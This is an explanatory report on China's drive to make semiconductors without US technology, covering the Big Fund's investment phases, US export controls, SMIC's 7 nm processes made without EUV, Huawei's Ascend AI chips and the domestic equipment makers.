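# China's effort to make chips without US technology

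## State money and US sanctions: how the effort began

Since 2014 the Chinese state has invested heavily in a domestic semiconductor industry, and since 2019 it has also tried to free that industry from American machines, parts and software. It first invested because China assembles much of the world's electronics but has long imported most of the chips inside them. Much of the money comes from the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The effort to replace American technology followed US sanctions on Huawei, a Shenzhen maker of phones and network equipment that lost its main chip supplier in 2020 as a result. The other most important firms are SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and the Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines. SMIC has since produced chips of the 7-nanometre generation (a trade name; smaller numbers are newer).

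### Making a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition machine lays a film of metal, insulator or semiconductor over the wafer. A lithography machine then projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film. Etching machines remove the film wherever the developed coating leaves it bare, cleaning machines wash off the residue, and polishing machines flatten the surface for the next layer. Inspection machines check for defects along the way. Making an advanced chip takes dozens of these rounds, with more than a thousand operations in total, and around three months.

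When the sanctions began, American firms were strong in nearly every step except lithography. Japanese and Dutch firms held most of the rest.

| Step | Leading US firms | Leading firms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Lithography | none | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
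| Cleaning | Lam Research | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Polishing | Applied Materials | Ebara (Japan) |
| Inspection | KLA, Applied Materials | Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec (Japan) |

ASML is far ahead of its rivals in lithography. It is the only company that sells machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government has never let it ship one of these machines to China. ASML also depends on American technology, because it makes light sources in San Diego.

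A wafer goes through these steps in a fixed order, and no machine can do another's job, so a fab without an etcher cannot finish a single chip. A fab without inspection machines can keep running, but engineers who cannot find the source of a defect cannot raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Machines also need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, so a supplier that withholds them can halt a line long after delivery.

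### Made in China 2025 and the first two phases of the Big Fund

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a national fund to support the chip industry. The fund, known as the Big Fund, opened that September. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan released the following year, set the effort's best-known targets. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES lists them on its *China's Big Fund* news page as 40% self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

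China missed the second target by a wide margin. Chips produced in the country met about 30% of domestic consumption in 2025, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, run large memory-chip fabs in China, so a count that includes their output is a poor guide to what Chinese firms can do. CSIS attributes part of the shortfall to customers. The government had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but they were reluctant because foreign ones were generally better.

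China had enough money for the effort. The Big Fund raised 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) for its first phase in 2014 and 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) for its second in 2019, according to Fortune (2024). A third phase followed in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), close to the $53 billion of incentives in the US CHIPS Act. CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion for all public funding since 2014. The three phases total about $96 billion, so if that estimate is right, at least a third of the money came through other channels, including local governments.

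The Finance Ministry was the largest owner of the first phase, with about 37%, ahead of the state-owned China Development Bank with 22% and the state tobacco monopoly with 11%. Both early phases favored fabs. The broker GF Securities estimated that at least 60% of the first phase's initial spending went into chip manufacturing, and another broker, CSC Financial, put the second phase's share at 75%. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which draws on Chinese trade media, counts 75 projects and 23 companies in the first phase, including SMIC, its smaller rival Hua Hong, the memory maker YMTC and the machine builder Naura. The second phase put more emphasis on suppliers as US restrictions grew, though its largest investment was still $1.5 billion for SMIC. Equipment and materials received only around 10% of it, according to DQIndia's *China’s Big Fund Phase III invests in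 lithographic material related company*. Chinese machine builders were still small, and the new fabs mostly used American, Japanese and Dutch equipment.

The Big Fund buys shares in companies instead of giving them grants, so its returns depend on how well they do. It plans to sell the shares eventually and use the proceeds elsewhere. Asia Society's *China’s Big Fund 3.0* describes the first phase as a move from plain state support towards a more market-driven model. Sayari, a firm that sells data on corporate ownership, counts more than 70 companies in which the fund holds a stake, all of them minority stakes. Many of those companies are themselves investment funds, which extends the Big Fund's reach to 2,793 entities over three layers of ownership. Buying shares can still subsidise a company if the fund accepts a lower return than a private investor would, or a longer wait. Outsiders can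 rarely tell how large that subsidy is.

The Big Fund has begun selling some of its holdings. In February 2026 the chip designer Anlogic disclosed that the fund would reduce its stake. Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) attributes this and a series of other sales to the fund's earlier phases reaching their exit stage. But in June the fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder, after SMIC issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion) to the five minority owners of its Beijing subsidiary, including the fund, in return for their 49%. Cao (2026), in *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*, takes the deal as evidence that the Chinese government still relies on the fund to finance expansion. The deal is weak evidence for this, because the fund exchanged an old stake for a new one, and SMIC gained full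 ownership of a fab but no new cash.

Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate the fund had invested in, had to go through a bankruptcy reorganisation. In July 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption commission began investigating the fund, its management company and several current and former executives. The fund stopped making new investments for some months and resumed in early 2023. Zhang Xin took over as its head that March. Two of the most senior men investigated, former president Lu Jun and former general manager Ding Wenwu, were still awaiting trial in 2026, according to an analysis titled *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*.

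Local governments also backed projects that failed. The best known is Hongxin, a company with no experience of making chips, which started in Wuhan in late 2017 with the city's backing. It planned to spend 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion) on a fab for 14-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips, nearly as much as the first phase of the Big Fund. In November 2019 a court suspended its right to use the factory land after a dispute with a contractor. A local government report of July 2020 put the funding gap at 112.3 billion yuan, almost nine-tenths of the planned spending. Hongxin did not qualify for national support because it had not completed its land purchases or environmental reports. The district government took it over in November 2020, and by March 2021 Hongxin had dismissed all its staff. It was one of six multibillion-dollar chip projects in China that failed between 2019 and 2021.

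### How US rules reach goods made abroad

Until 2019, China aimed to make more chips at home, and it was normal to use American machines to do so. The sanctions on Huawei changed that because of how US export law treats foreign products.

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive goods, software or technology covered by US export rules without a licence. Commerce added Huawei in May 2019. The rules cover anything shipped from the United States. Under the older test for products made elsewhere, the de minimis threshold, the rules apply if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of a product's value, or 10% for a few embargoed countries. Only parts and software that would themselves need a licence for the destination count. Under the 25% threshold, a Japanese machine worth $10 million would be covered if it contained $3 million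 of such parts, but not if it contained $2 million.

That threshold still allowed Huawei to get the phone processors it designed, which were made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. A finished chip contains very little American content, even if American machines were used to make it, so TSMC judged that its chips were below the 25% threshold and kept supplying Huawei, its second-largest customer.

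In May 2020 Commerce closed the gap with the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods based on how they are made rather than what they contain. It extended the rule to Huawei-designed chips made anywhere in the world with certain American equipment or equipment derived from American technology. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei, and it stopped shipping in mid-September, when a grace period ended. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August Commerce extended the rule to those too. Because every advanced fab in the world used American machines, Huawei was left with its stockpile and whatever chips Washington licensed, such as Qualcomm processors for phones without 5G. In December 2020 Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List too.

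In October 2022 the US extended its controls from particular Chinese companies to China as a whole, according to MERICS, a German institute for research on China. The new controls covered advanced AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. They also required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting any Chinese fab that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or memory chips past comparable limits. Servicing a machine counted as support, even if the fab had bought it legally years before. Within days ASML, a Dutch company, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

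The US controls took effect in October 2022, so they can explain little of the 9.8% fall in China's chip output that CSIS reports for that year. CSIS's evidence on buying habits is more useful. The controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to buy from domestic suppliers, as the government had long urged, because any of them might be the next to lose its foreign supplier.

### Why buying Chinese is not enough

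American technology anywhere in a Chinese fab's production line exposes the fab to US export controls, so the fab has a reason to remove it even if the replacement isn't Chinese. If a fab buys an etching machine from a Chinese company, the purchase helps the domestic industry, but if the machine contains American valves and an American power supply, the US government can still cut off the replacement parts. If other machines in the fab are American, the foreign direct product rule can also cover its chips, and under US law the fab then needs a licence to sell them to Huawei, even within China. A Japanese etcher with no American parts would protect the fab from US controls better than the Chinese one, though Japan has export controls of its own.

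In a 2025 study that CSIS cites, companies said that some Chinese chipmakers were designing US equipment out of their fabs. They said American toolmakers' sales in China were often still growing, but significantly more slowly than they otherwise would have been. Toolmakers have a commercial interest in looser controls, and lost sales cannot be observed, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

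News reports about Chinese chips often run together three different tests:

- A chip is made in China if a fab in China produced it, whoever built the machines. The 70% target measured roughly this.
- A chip is made on Chinese machines if Chinese companies built the equipment, which may still contain foreign parts. Fabs usually meet this test only in part, so claims about it tend to come as percentages.
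- A chip is free of US technology if it comes from a US-free production line, meaning one with no American machines, parts, software or servicing. A line of Japanese machines could qualify if they had no American content.

### Phase III of the Big Fund

The third phase, registered in May 2024, is the first that the state designed after the 2022 controls. It has 19 shareholders. The Finance Ministry holds 17.4% and the investment arm of China Development Bank 10.5%, according to TechNode (2024). The large state banks also took stakes. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China's *Announcement on External Investment* commits 21.5 billion yuan for a 6.25% stake. The 344 billion yuan is registered capital, which shareholders have committed to provide, not money the fund has spent.

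When the phase opened, Taipei Times (2024) cited a 2023 Reuters report that chipmaking equipment would be a main focus. By June 2025, DIGITIMES was reporting a plan to concentrate on the country's worst gaps, such as lithography and chip-design software. TrendForce sorts the investments up to August 2026 into three areas: equipment and materials, AI chips, and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit.

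Phase III of the Big Fund has been most active in equipment and materials. It invests in them through a fund called Guotou Jixin, which has 71 billion yuan of capital, 99.9% of it from phase III. Guotou Jixin put 450 million yuan into Piotech Jianke, which builds machines for bonding and stacking chips. *China chip toolmakers move to consolidate in self-reliance drive* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Big Fund was already the largest shareholder of the parent company, Piotech, with 16.5% in March 2026, but doesn't specify the phase. Phase III has also invested in Nantong Crystal, which makes synthetic quartz for photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern in lithography. China still imports most of its photomasks, according to DQIndia.

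In June 2026 Guotou Jixin bought shares in AMEC, one of China's largest makers of chipmaking machines, which was raising 1.5 billion yuan in connection with buying Hangzhou Sizone, a maker of polishing machines. The Securities Times article *中微公司配套募资引入大基金三期 战略收购杭州众硅收官* puts the phase III share of the issue at 53%. The underwriter's filing, 中信证券's *向特定对象发行股票发行过程和认购对象合规性的报告* (2026), describes a competitive share sale, which is very different from a grant. Investors bid against each other, and Guotou Jixin paid 800 million yuan at 290.88 yuan a share, above the minimum of 238.06. It may sell the shares after six months.

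A similar purchase followed in August, when Guotou Jixin paid 950 million yuan for nine-tenths of a share issue by Primarius, a developer of chip-design software. Primarius was buying two companies that license ready-made circuit designs, according to 证券时报's *688206，大基金三期重金入局！*. American companies dominate design software, so investing in it is as relevant to replacing US technology as investing in machines. The investments that TrendForce names do not include any maker of lithography machines.

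The AI investments include YunSilicon, which makes chips for connecting processors in data centres, and TsingMicro, which makes AI chips that compute inside the memory. Phase III also helped launch a separate AI industry fund of 60 billion yuan in January 2025. TrendForce found only two investments in packaging, one of them an 18% stake in Anhui Juhe Microelectronics.

In October 2026 Huaxin Dingxin, a phase III vehicle, took 15% of a Hua Hong company in Wuxi with a registered capital of $4.17 billion, according to registry data in 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026). Hua Hong is building a fab there for specialty chips, which do not need the newest technology. The stake corresponds to about $625 million, or about 4.2 billion yuan, nearly twice what phase III paid for its shares in Piotech Jianke, AMEC and Primarius together. Two months before the deal, TrendForce,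 following the Chinese outlet ijiwei, had concluded that phase III had turned away from mature fabs, and had assigned Huaxin Dingxin to packaging. The conclusion about mature fabs now looks premature.

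## SMIC's 7-nanometre chips and the factories linked to Huawei

### The 2020 plan for a plant without US technology

Within weeks of losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei was reportedly planning a Shanghai chip plant that would use no American technology. Caixin reported the project in October 2020, and the Financial Times followed with details in a story that the Los Angeles Times also ran, as *Huawei develops plan for chip plant to help beat U.S. sanctions* (2020). Two people briefed on the project said that Shanghai IC R&D Center (ICRD), a research company backed by the city government, would run the plant. The plant would start with 45-nanometre (nm) chips, which the leading chipmakers had introduced 15 years earlier, then move to 28 nm by the end of 2021 and 20 nm by late 2022.

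Chips at 20 nm would have been good enough for most of Huawei's 5G network equipment, but not for its phones. Engineers and executives said Huawei eventually wanted to use only Chinese machines, but analysts thought that was several years away. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, expected the line to use a mix of Chinese machines and second-hand foreign ones. It would then be free of US technology only if neither the second-hand machines nor the parts inside the Chinese ones were American. Huawei and ICRD declined to comment, and neither has since announced that the line reached any of the three targets.

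### The chip in the Mate 60 Pro

Huawei got its advanced phone chips from SMIC. It began selling the Mate 60 Pro in late August 2023 without publishing how powerful the phone's processor was, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, examined the phone within a day or so. It found a Kirin 9000s processor, which SMIC had made with its second 7 nm process, N+2.

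Analysts can identify a chip's factory by opening the package, photographing the silicon die inside and measuring its structures under an electron microscope, because the dimensions differ between chipmakers' processes. The Kirin 9000s die measured 107 mm², only 2% more than the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on its denser 5 nm process. Huawei probably saved space partly by putting two AI cores in its N+2 phone chips, where the Kirin 9000 had three, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026).

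SMIC's 7 nm chips had surfaced a year earlier, in a Bitcoin-mining machine made by MinerVa. A mining chip is much easier to make than a phone processor because it repeats one simple circuit many times and needs little memory. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* describes the chip as a possible step towards a true 7 nm process with compact memory cells as well as logic. With the Kirin 9000s, SMIC had a process that could make a complete phone processor. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* calls it the most advanced process without EUV that TechInsights had found in commercial use at a Chinese chipmaker.

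Analysts disagreed over whether the mining chip deserved the 7 nm label. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that its fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, were further apart than in TSMC's 10 nm process, and that two other key spacings were the same. TechInsights found similarities between the chip and TSMC's 7 nm process. The text of its report, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, refers to sanctions on the most advanced equipment, which is a much narrower claim than the title's suggestion that SMIC used no Western machines at all.

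### How to make 7 nm chips without EUV

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Immersion machines reach 1.35 by putting a layer of water under the lens, since the limit in air is 1. The factor k₁ depends on how well engineers control the exposure, and for evenly spaced lines it cannot go below 0.25. At that limit the formula gives:

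| | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch | Smallest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 71.5 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 20.5 nm |

ASML's machines come close to these limits. The company rates its best immersion machines at a half-pitch of 38 nm and its standard EUV machines at 13 nm.

SMIC's newest process in production, N+3, has metal lines at a pitch of 32.5 nm, less than half the smallest pitch that immersion lithography can print in one exposure. A fab can reach this pitch by patterning a layer in several rounds. One method is to print every other line, etch the pattern, and then print the missing lines in the gaps. The second exposure has to line up with the first. If lines and gaps are each 16 nm wide, an alignment error of 4 nm widens one gap to 20 nm and narrows the next to 12 nm, which can cause short circuits.

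Another method multiplies the lines without a second exposure. The fab prints temporary lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches away the film except on the sides of each line. It then removes the lines, which leaves two narrow ridges of film for every original line. Repeating the process on the ridges gives four. STEEL Team and colleagues concluded from cross-sections that SMIC most likely makes the fins of N+3 this way. It prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm, which an immersion machine can do easily, and two doublings reduce the pitch to 64 nm and then 32 nm. One doubling would not be enough, because even after a perfect immersion exposure it would only reduce the pitch to 35.7 nm.

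Each doubling adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps. The spacing now depends on the thickness of the film, so an uneven film gives uneven gaps. The fab also has to make further exposures to cut the ridges where the circuit requires breaks, and those have to line up too. Even rare failures add up over many steps. If a chip goes through 100 extra operations and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 90% of chips survive them all, but a success rate of 99.5% lowers that to about 61%.

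TSMC showed that 7 nm chips could be made without EUV when it produced its first ones in 2018. But making them this way leaves a fab more dependent on deposition and etching machines, where American companies are strongest. Export controls that kept EUV machines out of China therefore made those American machines more valuable to SMIC.

### Yields

SMIC does not publish yields for its 7 nm processes, so outside figures are estimates or leaks. In September 2023, just after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, research firms forecast a yield below 50%, against an industry norm of 90% or more. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that close to 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier.

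The later figure is lower but probably reflects a better process, because the AI chips are much larger. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A 40% yield on a 665 mm² AI die implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate 86% of 107 mm² phone dies would work. The estimate is rough because designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest.

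No comparable figure has come out for N+3. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by the technology site 3DTested, expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of its tightly spaced metal lines.

### Which machines SMIC used

The Kirin 9000s was made in China, but it fails the two stricter tests if reports about the machines used to make it are correct. Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that SMIC had used ASML immersion machines, and in March 2024 that it had also used equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said SMIC had obtained the American machines before the October 2022 controls. A teardown of the chip cannot confirm these reports because it does not show which machines the fab used.

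Neither report identifies Japanese machines. SMIC very probably had some, since Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material and develop the pattern. 3DTested describes the equipment for N+3 as a mix of machines bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools.

After October 2022, American engineers could no longer service SMIC's advanced production lines, but the lines still contained US technology. If Bloomberg's sources are right, SMIC needed a US licence to make the chip for Huawei.

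### The factories around Huawei

Reports since 2022 describe a group of companies, mostly in Shenzhen, that are building a chip supply chain with Huawei's help. Pengxinwei, led by a former Huawei executive, set out to make processors. SwaySure makes memory chips, and SiCarrier builds chipmaking machines.

Company records show that Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a city-owned investor, has put money into Pengxinwei, SwaySure and SiCarrier. This shows that the city supports the companies, but not that Huawei controls them. The US Commerce Department added Pengxinwei to the Entity List in December 2022, and SwaySure and SiCarrier two years later. The listings reflect US officials' conclusions, but the department does not publish its evidence.

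In August 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, had warned its members that Huawei had acquired at least two chip factories, was building three more under other companies' names, and was receiving about $30 billion from the state. The association's members compete with Chinese chipmakers and are affected by export controls, so it was not a neutral source.

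The most detailed account came from the Financial Times in May 2025. Its satellite images showed three large sites in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen, where construction had begun in 2022. People familiar with the project said Huawei ran one of them and planned to make 7 nm phone and AI chips there, while SiCarrier and SwaySure ran the others. They also said Huawei had shared staff and technology with the two companies and helped them raise money. Huawei has denied links to them. The claims about the sites' ownership and purpose come entirely from these interviews.

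Huawei is more open about research. Silicon UK's *Huawei Building Massive Chip R&D Centre In Shanghai*, which summarises a Nikkei report, describes a large site whose work includes developing lithography machines, though developing them is several steps away from running a fab with them.

None of this evidence shows that China has a working production line without US technology, even at the 45 nm generation planned for Shanghai in 2020. The Guanlan sites may contain many Chinese machines, but no one has published a list of their equipment.

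### N+3 and stacked chips

SMIC has kept improving its process without EUV. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified the N+3 process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip and classed it as an extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology. STEEL Team and colleagues found that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, a process from the same 7 nm family. N+3's most closely spaced metal lines are about 10% closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop processors, but the team warns that this measurement is cherry-picked. SMIC needs far more rounds of patterning than TSMC did for N6.

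The Kirin 9030 is still well behind the best phone chips. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's design and some from SMIC's process. The package in the Pro version that STEEL Team and colleagues opened also contained current-generation memory from South Korea's Samsung, though some Pro Max versions had memory from the Chinese maker CXMT.

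Huawei's next phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, stacks two dies to get more out of the same process. Huawei claims 55% more transistors per unit of area, according to Li's *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (2026). Die photographs published in September 2026 show one die for computing and one for fast memory, each about 121 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). A commentator who studied the photographs attributed the computing die to N+3 and the memory die to the older N+2.

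The density figure counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. The chip uses a total of about 241 mm² of silicon, against about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030, so each chip takes up more of SMIC's limited capacity. The same commentator thought each die should have a better yield than its predecessor, but the finished stack's yield might still be low. Huawei uses the chip only in the Mate 90 Pro Max and more expensive models.

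Huawei also presents the 9050 Pro as free of American technology. Amir (2026), in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*, reports this as a claim about components, and iGuRu.gr's *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro το νέο της chip χωρίς αμερικανική τεχνολογία* (2026) ties it to the processor cores, graphics unit and AI unit, which are parts of the design. Amir notes that Huawei had already declared its phones America-free in 2019. TSMC was then making their processors on American machines, and a year later Washington used that dependence to cut Huawei off. A claim about components does not address whether the chip's manufacture still depends on American machines.

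### Foreign parts in Huawei's AI chips

Huawei's Ascend processors, China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, have depended even more on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, that found computing dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. HBM is stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. TSMC could no longer supply Huawei, but it had made dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo. It stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024 after one of those dies was found in an Ascend processor. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

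Huawei designed the 910C, but some of its most important silicon came from Taiwan and South Korea, so the chip can fail even the loosest of the three tests. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

The current generation, the Ascend 950, relies more on Chinese suppliers. Its computing dies come from SMIC's N+3 process, and Huawei cut their size from about 665 mm² to 400 mm², probably to raise the yield. At the defect rate worked out above, the smaller die would raise the yield from 40% to about 58%. One version, the 950PR, replaces HBM with slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. The other, the 950DT, uses HBM for work that moves more data.

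For 2026 Epoch AI estimates a total of 1.5 million Ascend chips:

| Chip | Likely memory source | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

On these figures, about a third of the chips still need foreign memory, and only 16% have Chinese HBM. The mix is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from estimates of memory supply, not shipment records. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips together have less than 4% of the computing power of what Nvidia will ship in the year. One 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

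Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling these chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can supply. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to people cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the 950DT's 2026 output.

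Epoch AI sees high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the tightest constraint on Huawei, while Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, emphasise SMIC's factories. Both can be true, since Huawei has priority access to much of China's HBM and its smaller rivals also need SMIC. SMIC's results do not show which constraint is tighter. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China. But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive credited for the strong quarter were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which generally use older processes.

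### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives a rough idea of how much computing power these chips provide together. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated the site's computing power for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the servers could use. They then assumed that the buildings were filled with chips in line with estimates of Huawei's sales, with four months between sale and installation.

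They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips were running there, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but the central estimate of its computing power is only about 7% of their figure for the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Satellite images can show moving fans and water vapour, which indicate that a building is in use, but not which chips are inside. If the estimate of the chip mix is right, Horinger runs mostly on the generation of Ascend chips in which the teardown found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. The first building there planned for the Ascend 950 will probably not open until early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

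## Replacing foreign chipmaking machines, 2023 to 2026

### The 50% rule

Chipmakers in China need state approval to build or expand a fab, and in 2025 officials told applicants that at least half the equipment for the new capacity had to be Chinese. The government has not published this rule. Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) describes it, citing three people familiar with it.

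Applicants have to prove that they will reach the threshold through procurement tenders, in which suppliers bid for the fab's orders. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but make exceptions where Chinese machines are scarce. They also relax the rule for advanced production lines, because Chinese companies do not yet make everything those lines need. One of the sources said officials would prefer a share well above 50% and eventually want 100%.

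The rule covers only new capacity, so fabs can keep the machines they already have. It also treats all foreign machines alike. A fab that bought half its equipment from Chinese companies and half from American ones would comply but still be exposed to US export controls.

### Etching, deposition and polishing

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calculated how much of the world market Chinese toolmakers won between 2019 and 2024:

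| Machines | Chinese gain, 2019–2024 | Chinese share | Largest rival's share, 2024 | Main Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 8 points | almost 11% (2023) | US, 60% | Hwatsing |
| Dry etching | 9 points | 11% (2024) | US, 59% | Naura, AMEC |
| Deposition | 6 points | 7% (2024) | US, 61% | Naura, Piotech, AMEC |
| Lithography | almost none | very small | Netherlands, 79% | SMEE |

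These figures are shares of worldwide revenue, mostly based on what companies reported to TechInsights. The data do not show where each machine was sold, so Chinese companies' share of their home market could be much higher.

Hwatsing, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, accounts for nearly all the progress in polishing. Polishing machines are simpler than most others in a fab. Naura raised its share of physical vapor deposition machines, which coat wafers with metal, from 1% to 10%. But Chinese companies had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips.

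Since then, Chinese machines have moved closer to the most advanced lines. Two sources told Reuters in December 2025 that Naura was testing etching machines on SMIC's 7 nm line, soon after deploying others at 14 nm. The machines being tested may not reach production. Naura is better established in older processes. CSIS cites reports that it supplies 60% of the furnaces SMIC uses to heat wafers at 28 nm.

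Memory makers have gone further than SMIC. Before the US restricted exports to YMTC in 2022, American suppliers provided about half of its equipment, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC now aims for 70% Chinese machines, though its advanced chips still depend on foreign ones. YMTC makes flash memory, which suits Chinese toolmakers. Manufacturers fit more flash memory on a chip by stacking layers, so they rely more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography. Naura already supplies etching machines for memory chips with more than 300 layers.

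Naura also helps fabs keep their American machines running. After the 2023 controls stopped Lam Research from servicing some of its equipment in China, Naura developed replacements for worn electrostatic chucks, the parts that hold a wafer in place.

The rush to replace foreign machines has drawn in many companies. The head of a trade association counts around 10 developers of lithography machines and often 10 to 20 competitors in other categories, with little difference between their products, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026). The largest firms have begun buying others. Naura, for example, has taken control of Kingsemi, which makes machines for coating wafers with light-sensitive material.

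### What Chinese suppliers have replaced least

The China Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that Chinese companies supplied more than 40% of etching and deposition equipment in 2025, but only 25% of measurement and inspection equipment and 18% of lithography equipment (Van Gerven, 2026, *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*).

The 18% for lithography looks high compared with CSET's data. It probably includes simple machines for packaging and older chips, the only kind that SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, has sold steadily. Procurement records are consistent with this. Reuters counted 421 orders by state-affiliated bodies for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan ($120 million) in total. The average order was less than $300,000, while a single ASML immersion machine costs nearly $90 million.

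China is further behind in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines expose. Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for the types used in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Fabs use up photoresist continuously, so running a Chinese lithography machine would still require imports, mainly from Japan.

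CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* reports that American companies' dominance of chip-design software is also declining only slowly. China has more than 100 developers of such software. In an article that TrendForce summarised in March 2026, Chinese industry leaders still called the country's chip sector "small, fragmented and weak".

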